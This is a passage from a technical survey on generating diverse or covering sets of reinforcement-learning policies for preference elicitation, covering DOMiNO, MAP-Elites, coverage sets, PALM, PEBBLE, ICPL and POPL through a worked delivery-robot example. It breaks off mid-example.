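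Scoring a set of policies also requires a rule for combining the pairwise distances. Ghasemi and colleagues average them over all pairs, which can give a high score to a set full of duplicates. If three of six policies always use the corridor and the other three always use the courtyard, nine of the 15 pairs have a divergence of 1, and the average is 0.6. Measuring each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour avoids this problem, because every policy in that set has an exact copy and scores zero.

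### How DOMiNO trains its policies

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) combines the threshold with the nearest-neighbour distance. DOMiNO, short for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality, trains all the policies at once in one neural network that takes the policy's number as an input. Its diversity objective is half the sum of the squared distances from each policy's expected features to those of its nearest neighbour.

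Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and this objective depends on the whole set of policies. DOMiNO gets round the problem by taking the slope of the objective, which shows how much each state and action would add to the distance. For policy i with nearest neighbour j, the diversity reward is

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

The robot policy at (0.6, 0.4) differs from its neighbour at (0.8, 0.2) by (−0.2, 0.2), so each step in the courtyard earns 0.2 and each step in the corridor loses 0.2. This pushes the policy towards the courtyard, and the push grows as the two policies move apart.

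Designers who want a particular amount of variety can use a second version, which multiplies this reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The reward pushes policies apart when they are closer than the target and pulls them together when they are further apart. At the target it is zero, so training can improve the task reward.

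To enforce the threshold, DOMiNO trains each policy on a weighted average of the task reward and the diversity reward. The weight on the task reward increases when the policy's task reward is below αV* and decreases when it is above. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to handle constraints. The first policy trains on the task reward alone, and its current score serves as the estimate of V*, so the threshold will be too low if that policy performs poorly.

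The 2021 predecessor uses a similar constraint but adds policies one at a time, rewarding each for differing from those already in the set. Zahavy and colleagues tried two diversity rewards of their own. The first steers the new policy away from the average of the existing policies' features, but policies with opposite features cancel out in the average, so a new policy could copy either of them without penalty. The second calculates, in each state, a reward for differing from each existing policy and uses the smallest. With the second reward and α = 0.9, they found eight ways for a two-legged walker to stand, including on either leg and with the legs spread. Across the standing and walking tasks, all but one of the policies met the threshold. They judged variety only by looking at the movements, because they saw no consensus on how to measure it.

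The paper also suggests a use close to preference elicitation, in which engineers tuning a walking robot's reward would have several gaits to choose from at each attempt, but it does not test this with engineers.

### What changes as the threshold falls

Lowering α admits more policies, so the most varied set above the threshold cannot become less varied. In most of DOMiNO's experiments, the measured variety increased. The exception was a walking task, where some lower thresholds gave less variety. Zahavy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. First, DOMiNO tends to find policies that only just meet the threshold, and there may be fewer ways to earn exactly half the best reward than to earn at least half. Second, walking that earns less reward may be less stable, which leaves fewer ways to do it.

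This tendency to settle at the threshold matters for preference elicitation because lowering α from 0.9 to 0.5 would replace most of the strong policies with weaker ones, rather than just add weaker ones to the pool. Apart from the first policy, most of the pool would earn about half the best reward. Designers who want both strong and unusual candidates could train sets at several thresholds and combine them, though this would require more training.

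On the walker's standing task, policies in larger sets were closer to their nearest neighbours at every threshold, as expected when more policies share the same space.

Zahavy and colleagues compared DOMiNO with a fixed weighted sum of task reward and diversity. As they changed the weight, the results jumped from varied policies with little reward to good policies with little variety. This happens if, for example, each unit of diversity lowers reward by two units. Valuing a unit of diversity at less than two units of reward then produces no diversity, and valuing it at more than two produces as much as possible. No weight reliably produces a mixture, but a threshold on reward can set any balance between the two.

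Ghasemi and colleagues use such a weighted sum, so their method has no competence threshold. It maximises the average reward plus λ times the average divergence, where λ sets the importance of diversity. They tested it on simulated grids of 19 by 19 squares, divided into rooms with doors between them. The nine-room grid had six sensible combinations of doors leading to the goal, and they asked for six policies. At λ = 2, several policies were nearly identical. At λ = 8, the policies used more of the doors, although in one example two pairs of policies still took the same doors. Around that value, the average reward began to fall sharply, because in some trials the weighted sum was higher for policies that differed greatly from one another but never reached the goal.

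Asking for more policies did not always produce a distinct route for each one. In one trial with λ = 8, a set of four contained four distinct routes, but a set of six contained only five. A small environment may not have enough good solutions that differ meaningfully. Ghasemi and colleagues intend a person to choose from the set according to preferences that the known reward leaves out, but they did not test this with people. Their algorithm requires a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, which restricts it to fairly small problems.

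A test of DOMiNO gives some evidence that a varied set of policies is useful when conditions change. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies on a normal walker, then altered the simulation, for example by switching off two joints at regular intervals. They ran each policy ten times, picked the one with the highest reward and tested it on 40 more runs. Under small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only for reward, but under large changes it earned roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, and the researchers infer that all ten had learned the same behaviour. These ten shared one network, so the result is not direct evidence about separate runs with different seeds.

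In this test, as in elicitation, someone learns what matters and then chooses from a fixed set of policies. But the chooser measured the reward directly and accurately, and the goal was still to walk or stand. A user's answers are noisier and may concern something quite different.

### Different treatments in intensive care

Masood and Doshi-Velez train policies one after another. The objective for each new policy is the task objective plus a fixed weight times the policy's discrepancy from the most similar earlier one. In their simulated tasks, this gave varied policies without a loss of reward. Two other methods produced very different policies that performed poorly, and Masood and Doshi-Velez stress that diversity means little below some level of quality. They also tried their method on hospital records.

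The medical data covered 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Every half hour, a policy chose one of six doses of fluids and one of six doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 36 possible actions. The researchers could not try new policies on patients, so they compared policies by the probabilities each policy assigned to the recorded treatments. During training, they measured a policy's quality by the likelihood it gave those treatments, which favours policies that stay close to what clinicians did.

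They then estimated the value of each policy by giving more weight to stays in which the clinicians had acted as that policy would. The four policies scored about 9.33 on patients held back from training, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians. For one patient whose stay they plotted, one policy almost always chose a low dose of vasopressors with a medium dose of fluids, while two others were more likely to give medium and high doses of vasopressors.

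The difference of 0.04 is too small to show that the policies are better than the clinicians. The estimate also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and recovery. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked worse in ways nobody wrote down, the estimate could be wrong for the more aggressive policies. The test does show that policies with nearly the same estimated value can recommend different treatments. Masood and Doshi-Velez propose giving such a set to clinicians for review, but no clinician chose among these four.

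### MAP-Elites and a grid of behaviours

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, takes another route. It belongs to a family of evolutionary methods known as quality-diversity algorithms, and it needs no formula for the distance between policies. Designers choose a few measures of behaviour and divide their possible values into a grid. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Create some random policies, test them, and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
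2. Pick a stored policy and change it slightly at random.
3. Test the new policy to find its reward and its cell.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it earns more reward than the policy already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the robot's designers use speed as the task reward and divide the 0-to-10 gentleness scale into four equal bands. A, D and E all fall in the lowest band, where only A is kept because it is the fastest, with a speed of 9. The second band is empty, C is the only policy in the third, and B is the only one in the fourth. The final pool is A, B and C, which leaves out the poor policy and the near-duplicate.

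This result depends partly on where the cell borders lie. If a border ran between gentleness scores of 2 and 2.1, both A and E would survive. An empty cell also accepts any policy, however bad, so designers may still need to apply a competence threshold at the end. And a policy that gets lucky in a short test can keep better ones out of its cell.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of measures. The bed-allocation rules that Johnston and colleagues studied have 16 features, and splitting each into two bands would produce 65,536 cells. Zahavy and colleagues mention variants that divide the space into a fixed number of regions, keep an unstructured collection instead of a grid, or combine evolution with reinforcement learning.

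The variety that each method so far produces also depends on which features of behaviour it measures. DOMiNO's walkers differ in joint positions and speeds, which may not be the differences a user notices. Designers can instead let a neural network learn the features. Zahavy and colleagues tested this with 20 seeds, measuring the distance between policies in joint positions and speeds. The distance was 1.01 for policies trained to differ in learned features and 1.21 for policies trained to differ in joint positions and speeds directly. The learned features therefore captured much of the same variety, but the test did not measure which differences people care about. A later section covers measures of behaviour learned from people.

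### When the threshold excludes what a user wants

The main argument for a varied pool is that the task reward leaves out something users care about, so the same reward is a questionable test for admitting policies to the pool. Ghasemi and colleagues also start from an incomplete reward, but their method, like the others, steers policies towards a high score on it.

If the robot's designers use speed alone as the task reward, the best policy is A, with 9 points. The table shows which policies pass at different thresholds. The third column gives the loss to the example user, whose weights are 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for gentleness. The last column gives the average loss if users' speed weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both columns assume each user gets the best policy in the pool.

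| Threshold α | Policies that pass | Loss to the example user | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, E | 2.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.65 | A, C, E | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | A, B, C, E | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the pool contains only two nearly identical policies, so questioning cannot help the example user. With the average of speed and gentleness as the reward, the same threshold admitted every useful policy. The harm therefore depends on both α and how well the task reward represents what users want. Even the balanced reward could exclude someone's favourite. A robot that scores 0.5 for speed and 10 for gentleness would average 5.25 and miss the requirement of 5.4, but it would be worth 7.15 to the example user, more than B.

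A short calculation shows when a threshold is safe. Suppose a user's utility is the task reward plus a personal term g, in the same units, and let G be the largest difference in g between any two policies. The user's favourite must be worth at least as much to them as the policy with the highest task reward. Its personal term can be at most G higher, so its task reward can be at most G lower. The threshold therefore cannot exclude the favourite as long as

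(1 − α)V* ≥ G

For a user with a speed weight of 0.9, dividing the utility by 0.9 gives speed + 0.11 × gentleness. Gentleness varies by 8 points across the five policies, so G is 0.89. A threshold of 0.9 allows a loss of 0.9 points of speed, which is just enough to cover G. For the example user, the same calculation gives a G of 18.7, which is more than the fastest robot's total reward, so no positive threshold gives this guarantee. Designers seldom know G, but they can ask users how much of the task reward they would give up for everything else.

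One response is to lower α, but this weakens the pool, because a method that searches for differences will find the many ways of doing a task badly. In the table, a threshold of 0.2 admits B but would also admit a robot that scores 2 on speed and 0 on gentleness. Such candidates, like D, make poor questions. The search must also cover a larger space with the same number of policies, so it may miss the useful ones.

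Another response is to treat the task reward as one feature among several and let users decide how much of it to give up. Designers can then replace the threshold with a rule that removes only dominated policies, which would keep B. However, they must name and measure gentleness, and each extra feature adds a weight to estimate and more trade-offs for the pool to cover. A policy whose advantage nobody has listed, such as the quiet version of B, could still be removed.

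Some requirements should remain thresholds even if users would trade them away. A customer may be happy with a robot that saves time by bumping into strangers, but that harms the strangers. For goals that concern only the user, the minimum could come from the user's own answers. PB², described in a later section, applies its threshold to a reward learned from such answers.

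## Generating policies that cover several known objectives

If the designers can list and measure everything users care about, and only each user's weights are unknown, they can aim for a pool that contains a best policy for every possible set of weights. They then don't need a threshold on a single reward or a general measure of how differently two policies behave.

### What a coverage set keeps and leaves out

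*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls such a pool a coverage set, or a convex coverage set if the utilities are linear. For the delivery robot, the best policy is B when the speed weight is below 3/7, C when it is between 3/7 and 4/7, and A when it is above 4/7, so A, B and C form a convex coverage set. The Pareto frontier also contains E, which is not needed if the utilities are linear.

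E is unnecessary because randomly mixing A and C does slightly better. A robot that runs A on 97.5 per cent of deliveries and C on the rest averages 8.925 for speed and 2.1 for gentleness. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that the averages random policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, so one policy per corner is enough. If designers added a hundred policies that, like E, fall just short of a mix of A and C, and none dominated another, the frontier would grow by a hundred but the coverage set would stay at three.

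At a speed weight of 4/7, A and C are both worth 6.0, and so is every random mix of the two. The set of all policies that are best for some weights can therefore be infinite, as *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) points out. A coverage set needs only one of the tied policies.

The saving depends on linear utility. In the survey's example, a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a third site with smaller amounts of both. The third site may never be the best choice, whatever the prices, yet the owner may prefer it because it partly satisfies both kinds of client. The same would happen with the robot if C scored 5 on both features instead of 6. C would still be on the frontier, but the coverage set would not include it, because either A or B would be worth at least 5.5 at any weights. The customer who insists on a gentleness of at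 least 5 would have to take B, which has a speed of 2 compared with C's 5.

Random mixing can help here too. A robot that runs A on four days in seven and B on the other three averages 6 for speed and 5 for gentleness, which is better than the weakened C. Hayes and colleagues explain that, if users accept such mixtures, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best policy for any utility that rises with each objective. But they expect patients would object to a random choice of medicines. A customer who wants every parcel handled gently would also object, because the robot would run A, which has a gentleness of 2, on more than half the days. For these users, designers need to cover the whole frontier.

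### Learning the weights from a few policies

Shao and colleagues learn the user's weights without computing a coverage set. Their method chooses about as many policies as there are objectives, uses them to learn the weights, and then computes the best policy for those weights. The final recommendation can be any policy, so missing candidates cause no approximation error.

In their model, the user's only limitation is that they answer "indistinguishable" when the utilities differ by ε or less. The method also assumes that the designers know all the transition probabilities, that no reward is negative, and that the user could choose to do nothing, which scores zero on every objective.

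The method first computes a specialist for each of the k objectives, meaning a policy that maximises that objective alone. The user compares the specialists one after another, which takes k − 1 questions, and the winner becomes the benchmark. The example user, with a speed weight of 0.3, prefers B to A.

At least one of the k specialists is worth at least 1/k as much to the user as their favourite policy, which is enough for it to serve as the benchmark. This is because the favourite scores no higher on each objective than the specialist in that objective, so its utility cannot exceed the sum of the specialists' utilities.

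To recover k weights, the method generally needs k policies whose lists of scores are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. The specialists do not always meet this condition. In a three-objective example from Shao and colleagues, the specialists score (8, 4, 2), (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) and (1, 2, 3). The middle list is 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the last, so the user's opinion of that policy follows from their opinion of the other two. A fourth policy, with scores of (1, 3, 2), supplies the missing information. The first specialist dominates this policy, so the missing information would not affect the recommendation here, but it could in a task with more policies.

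The method therefore finds the directions at right angles to all the lists of scores chosen so far, and picks the policy that reaches furthest along any of them, forwards or backwards. The direction at right angles to B's scores of (2, 9) is (9, −2). When this direction is scaled to length one, A reaches 8.4 along it, E 8.2, C 4.6 and D 0.8, so the method picks A. This step requires no answers from the user and there are only k possible benchmarks, so the designers can prepare k sets of policies in advance and reuse them for everybody.

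The remaining questions measure how much each chosen policy is worth relative to the benchmark. A direct comparison of A and B shows only which is better, so the method dilutes the better one. It asks the user to compare A with a mix that runs B with probability q and otherwise does nothing. The mix is worth 6.9q to the example user, and A is worth 4.1. With ε = 0.1, the search goes as follows:

| Share of B in the mix, q | Utility of the mix | User's answer |
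|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.45 | A |
| 0.75 | 5.18 | The mix |
| 0.625 | 4.31 | The mix |
| 0.5625 | 3.88 | A |
| 0.594 | 4.10 | Indistinguishable |

A is therefore worth about 0.594 times as much as B. If w is the speed weight, then

9w + 2(1 − w) = 0.594 × [2w + 9(1 − w)]

and w = 0.30. With more objectives, each further policy adds one such equation, and the last equation makes the weights add up to 1. The search can start at 0.5 here because the user has already chosen B over A. Shao and colleagues start it at a ratio of 2k, since some of the chosen policies may be worth more than the benchmark.

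### What the bounds promise

The number of questions grows at most in proportion to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives. Doubling the objectives therefore slightly more than doubles the questions. A more discerning user has to answer only a few more, because each answer halves the remaining range.

The guarantee on the loss is weaker, because the bound is proportional to the cube root of ε and grows exponentially with the number of independent objectives. A variant of the method ignores directions in which no policy scores much, which reduces the bound to a multiple of k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3), where k is the number of objectives. Doubling the number of objectives then multiplies the bound by about 4.5. Halving the bound would require an ε eight times smaller, but extra questions do not reduce ε, because it describes how finely the user can judge. Shao and colleagues leave open whether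 the cube root is necessary.

These theorems assume idealised users. Real users make mistakes, and a search that halves the range at each step cannot recover from one. If the example user followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, they would answer the first question in the table wrongly about a third of the time. After a wrong answer, the search would stay below 0.5, and the estimated speed weight could not exceed 0.24. The recommendation would still be B for this user, but a user with a speed weight of 0.45 who wrongly preferred the mix at q = 0.75 would get B instead of C, a loss of 0.15.

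Doing nothing is also hard to score as zero on every objective. A parked robot delivers nothing, but it bumps into nobody, so most people would give it full marks for gentleness. The designers would have to redefine gentleness, perhaps as the number of parcels delivered undamaged. Customers who need a delivery every day may also value a robot that works half the time at much less than half its full value, in which case their answers would give the wrong ratio.

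### Comparing small sets of runs

In a second version of the method, the user compares the weighted sets of runs described earlier instead of full tables of states and actions. Each run is one the policy could produce, and a larger task does not require more runs. This should make the comparison easier, although Shao and colleagues did not test it with users.

The construction relies on Carathéodory's theorem, which states that any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. Here each point is the list of total scores from one run. Because the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, the algorithm builds them step by step. It starts with one-step runs and keeps at most k + 1 of them. It then extends each by every possible next state, reduces the set to at most k + 1 again, and repeats until the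 runs are complete. At each stage, it uses the average reward still to come from each state to keep the overall averages exact. A user with a linear utility therefore gives the same answers as before, and the bounds still hold.

A policy can have several such sets, and they can give different impressions. Suppose A's deliveries have four equally common outcomes, with speed and gentleness scores of (10, 0), (10, 4), (8, 0) and (8, 4). Showing (10, 0) and (8, 4) with equal weights gives the correct averages of 9 and 2, and suggests a robot that is rough when it hurries. Showing (10, 4) and (8, 0) with equal weights gives the same averages, but suggests a robot that does either well on both objectives or badly on both. Only a user with a linear utility is sure to value the two sets equally.

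### Nondominated policies for an uncertain reward

Earlier work also addressed rewards that depend on an unknown user. In *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) used bound queries, which test whether a reward lies above or below a stated number. They aimed to learn only as much about the reward as they needed to find a near-optimal policy.

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) defined a nondominated policy as one that is best for at least one reward function consistent with the information so far. This condition is stricter than being on the Pareto frontier, and E would not meet it. They wanted to recommend the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret for a given reward function is measured against the best policy for that function, which is nondominated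 by definition, so the calculation only needs to compare the recommendation with nondominated policies.

Their algorithm, πWitness, builds the set as follows:

1. Start with the best policy for any one possible reward function.
2. Take a policy from the set and change the first action it takes from one state.
3. Look for a possible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy in the set.
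4. If there is one, compute the best policy for that reward function and add it to the set.
5. Stop when no such change to any policy in the set turns up a new reward function.

Regan and Boutilier proved that if the set is incomplete, at least one of these small changes will reveal a gap. They also showed that if a partial set falls short of the full set by at most e points under every reward function, the worst-case regret of the resulting recommendation is at most 2e above the minimum. Without C, the robot's coverage set falls short by at most 0.5 points, which happens at equal weights, so the extra regret is at most 1.

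They tested partial sets on randomly generated problems with six reward parameters. The error in the calculated regret fell below 2 per cent after about 300 policies for 128-state problems and 500 for 256-state problems. The larger sets took just under two hours to build, but this happens before the questioning starts. Each regret calculation then took less than half a second, fast enough to use between questions. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, went on to add and remove policies during elicitation.

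### Small portfolios

More recent work examines how many policies are enough if users can accept a small loss. For the robot, offering only C loses up to a third of the best achievable utility, because someone who cares about only one feature gets 6 points instead of 9. Offering A and B loses at most 8.3 per cent, which happens when the user weights the features equally, and offering all three loses nothing.

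*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) defines a portfolio as a set of policies that contains a nearly best one for each of a given family of ways to combine the objectives. The family it studies ranges from counting only the lowest value to taking a plain average, so it does not cover individual weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to linear weights. Its algorithm, PALM, builds portfolios of language models, each of which can require an expensive training run.

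PALM starts with a grid of possible weights, spaced more finely where a weight is small, because a change from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles an objective's importance. It then computes new policies only where the existing ones may not be good enough. For the robot, it might first find B at a speed weight of 0 and A at a speed weight of 1, each worth 9. The best achievable utility is a convex function of the weights, so its upper bound at 0.5 is the average of these two values, which is also 9. A and B are worth only 5.5 there, so PALM computes a new policy and finds C, worth 6.0. At 0.25, the upper bound is 7.5, halfway between 9 and 6. B is worth 7.25 there, or 97 per cent of the bound, so with a tolerance of 5 per cent PALM can skip this point without computing the best policy for it. Finally, it removes policies that the others make redundant.

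Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks, with these results for the largest portfolio in each:

| Task | Objectives used | Weights in the grid | Policies computed | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and helpful answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Better and safer answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful, harmless and humorous answers | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer, a set of answer-quality scores | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

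The researchers compared each PALM portfolio with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. PALM's largest percentage loss was lower or about the same throughout, but its largest loss in points was sometimes higher for small portfolios. The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because it computed extra policies and discarded some, while the simpler methods kept all of theirs. PALM generally did worse with an evenly spaced grid and a similar number of computed policies, so its choice of grid also seems to help. All the losses are based on automatic reward scores, not people's judgements.

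Evenly spaced weights can waste a place in the pool on a policy that behaves much like another. In one example from the safety task, a policy with equal weights replied to a test question almost exactly as one of the single-objective policies did. The policy with PALM's weights, about 0.70 and 0.30, gave a reply that differed from both single-objective replies.

Kim and colleagues also argue that methods like Shao and colleagues' need preference data from every user, and that these data can be costly to collect and may go out of date. Users could instead look at every policy in a portfolio of three to six. However, the guarantee limits only the approximation error, so a user who picks the wrong policy can still lose more than that limit.

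### How the set grows with the number of objectives

Regan and Boutilier measured how the number of nondominated policies grew with the number of reward parameters on random problems with 64 states. The average was 2 policies with two parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The average computing time rose from about one second to 22 hours. Results varied widely between problems, and with six and eight parameters the standard deviations were almost as large as the averages. The number of states mattered much less. With a reward that depended on two attributes, increasing the states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.

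In the worst case, the size of an exact set grows exponentially with the number of objectives. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes a task with d yes-or-no choices, each of which affects a different objective. If users may like or dislike each outcome, every combination of choices is the only best policy for someone. An exact set then needs 2ᵈ policies, or 1,024 for ten choices, and randomly mixing policies cannot reduce this number.

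Accepting a loss does not remove the exponential growth from the guarantees. Kim and colleagues prove that a portfolio for d objectives needs at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d − 1)

policies, where μ and α set the tolerances. If μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, users lose at most 10 per cent of the best achievable utility, plus a fixed amount that depends on the size of the rewards. For language models, a penalty for straying from the original model can add to that amount. The formula then allows about 1,100 policies for two objectives, 920,000 for three and 680 million for four. The portfolios in the experiments had three to six policies, so the formula is a poor guide to what a particular task needs, though their tolerances were not necessarily the same.

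Real tasks may need fewer policies because their objectives overlap. Kim and colleagues chose four scores with little overlap from HelpSteer's 19. When they tested the resulting portfolios on weights spread over all 19, the largest losses rose only moderately. They also show that the bound grows polynomially with the total number of objectives if each user cares about only a few. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reduces the number of objectives to make larger problems manageable.

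Designers can also postpone part of the work until they know the weights. Shao and colleagues compute the final policy after asking the questions, so they need only about k policies to ask them, even if an exact coverage set would contain thousands. *Lossless First-Action Menus* proposes storing only the possible first actions and planning the rest later. In its example with 2ᵈ policies, a single first action is enough. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy* replaces the stored set with one policy that takes the weights as an input.

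Planning after a user's preferences are known requires an accurate model of the task and enough computing time for each user. It also makes the policies harder to check. Kim and colleagues point out that human review and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour are expensive to repeat for each policy, which favours a small fixed set. A hospital could review five treatment policies before offering any to patients, but not a separate policy for every possible set of weights.

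## Generating candidates when no one has written the reward

A competence threshold requires a task reward, and a coverage set requires a list of measurable objectives. Sometimes designers have neither. For example, nobody has a formula for a humanlike jump or a comforting reply to someone in mourning, although most people recognise both. Researchers have tried four other sources of candidates: exploration without a reward, reward functions written by a language model, the preferences of earlier users, and answers sampled from language models.

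### Exploring before the first question

Methods that learn a reward from comparisons often start with an untrained policy, whose actions are more or less random. Two clips of a robot twitching on the spot look much the same, so the user's choice between them reveals almost nothing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the robot explore before anyone answers a question, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states whether or not they are relevant to the task.

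The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states that the robot visits:

H = −E[ log p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. A delivery robot that divides its time equally between four rooms has an entropy of 1.39. If it spends 97 per cent of its time in one room and 1 per cent in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17.

Because p(s) is hard to estimate for a robot with continuous joint angles, PEBBLE uses the distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far, s⁽ᵏ⁾, which is small in crowded regions and large in empty ones:

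r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Suppose k is 1 and the state is the robot's position in a corridor. The robot has already been at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0 metres. Going back to 1.15 metres earns a reward of log 0.05, or −3.0, while going to 4 metres earns log 2, or 0.7. The reward for a place shrinks as visits accumulate, which encourages the robot to keep moving.

After this phase, the user compares short clips, and PEBBLE fits a reward model to the answers and trains the policy on it. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience. Lee and colleagues tested the exploration phase and the recalculation on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. Recalculating the rewards improved how well the robot finally walked, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. This supports the claim that exploration makes the user's answers more useful,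 but the test did not assess the early behaviour as a set of candidates.

Most of that behaviour would make poor candidates. A robot can reach many unfamiliar states by falling over in different ways, and there are usually far more ways to fall over than to walk. The clips also come from different moments in the training of one policy, so the method provides varied clips to ask about but no pool of finished policies to recommend.

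Such clips can still make reasonable questions about, say, speed. But the user's answers also have to teach the robot to stay upright and hold on to the parcel, which uses up questions on things all users agree about. PB², described in a later section, begins with the same kind of exploration.

### Reward functions written by a language model

Language models already contain a good deal of information about what walking or opening a door involves, and they can write a reward function as program code. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, combine this ability with a person's choices. ICPL, short for In-Context Preference Learning, works as follows:

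1. Give the language model a description of the task and the code for the simulated environment. Ask for K reward functions, and keep asking until K of them run without errors.
2. Train one policy on each function and record a video of it.
3. Ask a person to pick the best and the worst video.
4. Show the language model the two reward functions behind those videos. Add a record of how the parts of the functions changed during training and a summary of the differences between earlier winners. Ask for K new functions.
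5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then ask the person to choose among the winners of all the rounds.

The language model needs no retraining, because all the information goes into its prompt. Yu and colleagues ran five rounds with six functions in each. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds need 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

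The candidates' competence comes from the language model's knowledge of the task and from a full training run for each. Their variety is less certain, because different reward formulas can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the language model writes six rewards for the delivery robot, each equal to speed plus a multiple of gentleness, with the multiple rising from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. All six select A from the five policies in the running example. C becomes the best only when the multiple exceeds 0.75, and B only when it exceeds 1.33. ICPL does not check for such duplicates. Yu and colleagues observed that the results depended on the diversity of the initial reward functions, and they list relying on the language model for this diversity as a limitation.

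The first experiments covered nine simulated tasks. In each round, a program rather than a person picked the best and worst policy, using a task score that was not given to the language model. The table shows four of the tasks, and higher scores are better. The fourth column gives the result when the language model wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback.

| Task | PEBBLE, 49 answers | PEBBLE, 15,000 answers | Language model, no answers | ICPL, 49 answers |
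|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot hand | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |

On two of the nine tasks, every method got the top score. On the other seven, the language model without feedback scored higher than PEBBLE did with 15,000 answers. Most of ICPL's advantage over PEBBLE therefore comes from the language model's prior knowledge, and a smaller part comes from the answers. Each score is the highest from five repetitions, and within each repetition the program kept the best policy it found. The scores therefore show that the pool contained a competent policy, but they overstate how competent a typical candidate was.

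Seven volunteers then took the program's place, five of them on tasks from the first experiment. Yu and colleagues left out the tasks that the language model could solve without feedback. They also left out one in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because viewers could not tell from a video whether it was obeying. On the ant task, the volunteers' choices produced a score of 11.14, between the 9.35 without feedback and the 12.04 with the program's error-free choices. On the humanoid task, the score was 8.39, compared with 8.31 without feedback, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Yu and colleagues report an improvement over no feedback on three of the five tasks.

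The other two volunteers worked on a task with no obvious score, making a humanoid jump like a real person. The most common solution was to lift one leg and push off with the other, which gets the robot off the ground but does not look human. In the first round of one trial, the volunteer passed over a robot that jumped this way and chose one that appeared to try to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both knees and lowered its upper body before jumping.

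A competence threshold based on height would have removed the candidate that led to this jump. That candidate would have been a bad recommendation, but it was a better starting point for the language model than more successful candidates. Strict standards in the early rounds can therefore do harm when a method builds new candidates from old ones.

Twenty other volunteers compared the final ICPL jump with one that a volunteer had picked from 180 attempts made without feedback. Seventeen preferred the ICPL jump. This is good evidence that people liked that video better, but weaker evidence about the method, because all 20 votes concern the same pair of videos. The experiment also tested a standard that most people share, not a difference in personal taste. The volunteers giving feedback had to wait several hours for new policies to train before they could answer again.

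### Keeping policies for groups that nobody has labelled

Answers from earlier users show which differences people care about, so designers can use them to build a pool for the next user. But the records may not include each user's group. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that hands people objects. Whether someone wants the object on the left or the right may depend on which hand they use, but the learning system has data only on their choices.

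Their method, POPL, keeps a population of policies and treats every recorded answer as an objective of its own. A policy passes an answer if it is more likely to take the actions in the clip that the person preferred than the actions in the other clip. POPL then chooses which policies to keep by lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing:

1. Put the recorded answers in a random order.
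2. Take the first answer and discard every policy that fails it. If all of them fail, skip the answer.
3. Continue through the answers until one policy remains or the answers run out. If several remain, pick one at random.
4. Copy the chosen policy into the next population, then start again with a new random order until that population is full.
5. Make a small random change to each policy, and repeat the whole process.

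Suppose earlier customers of the delivery robot left 11 answers. In eight, the customer preferred a quick route through a crowd to a detour. In two, the customer preferred the detour, and in one, the customer preferred a robot that holds its parcel to one that drops it. There are three policies: the first takes the quick route and holds the parcel, the second takes the detour and holds it, and the third takes the quick route and drops it.

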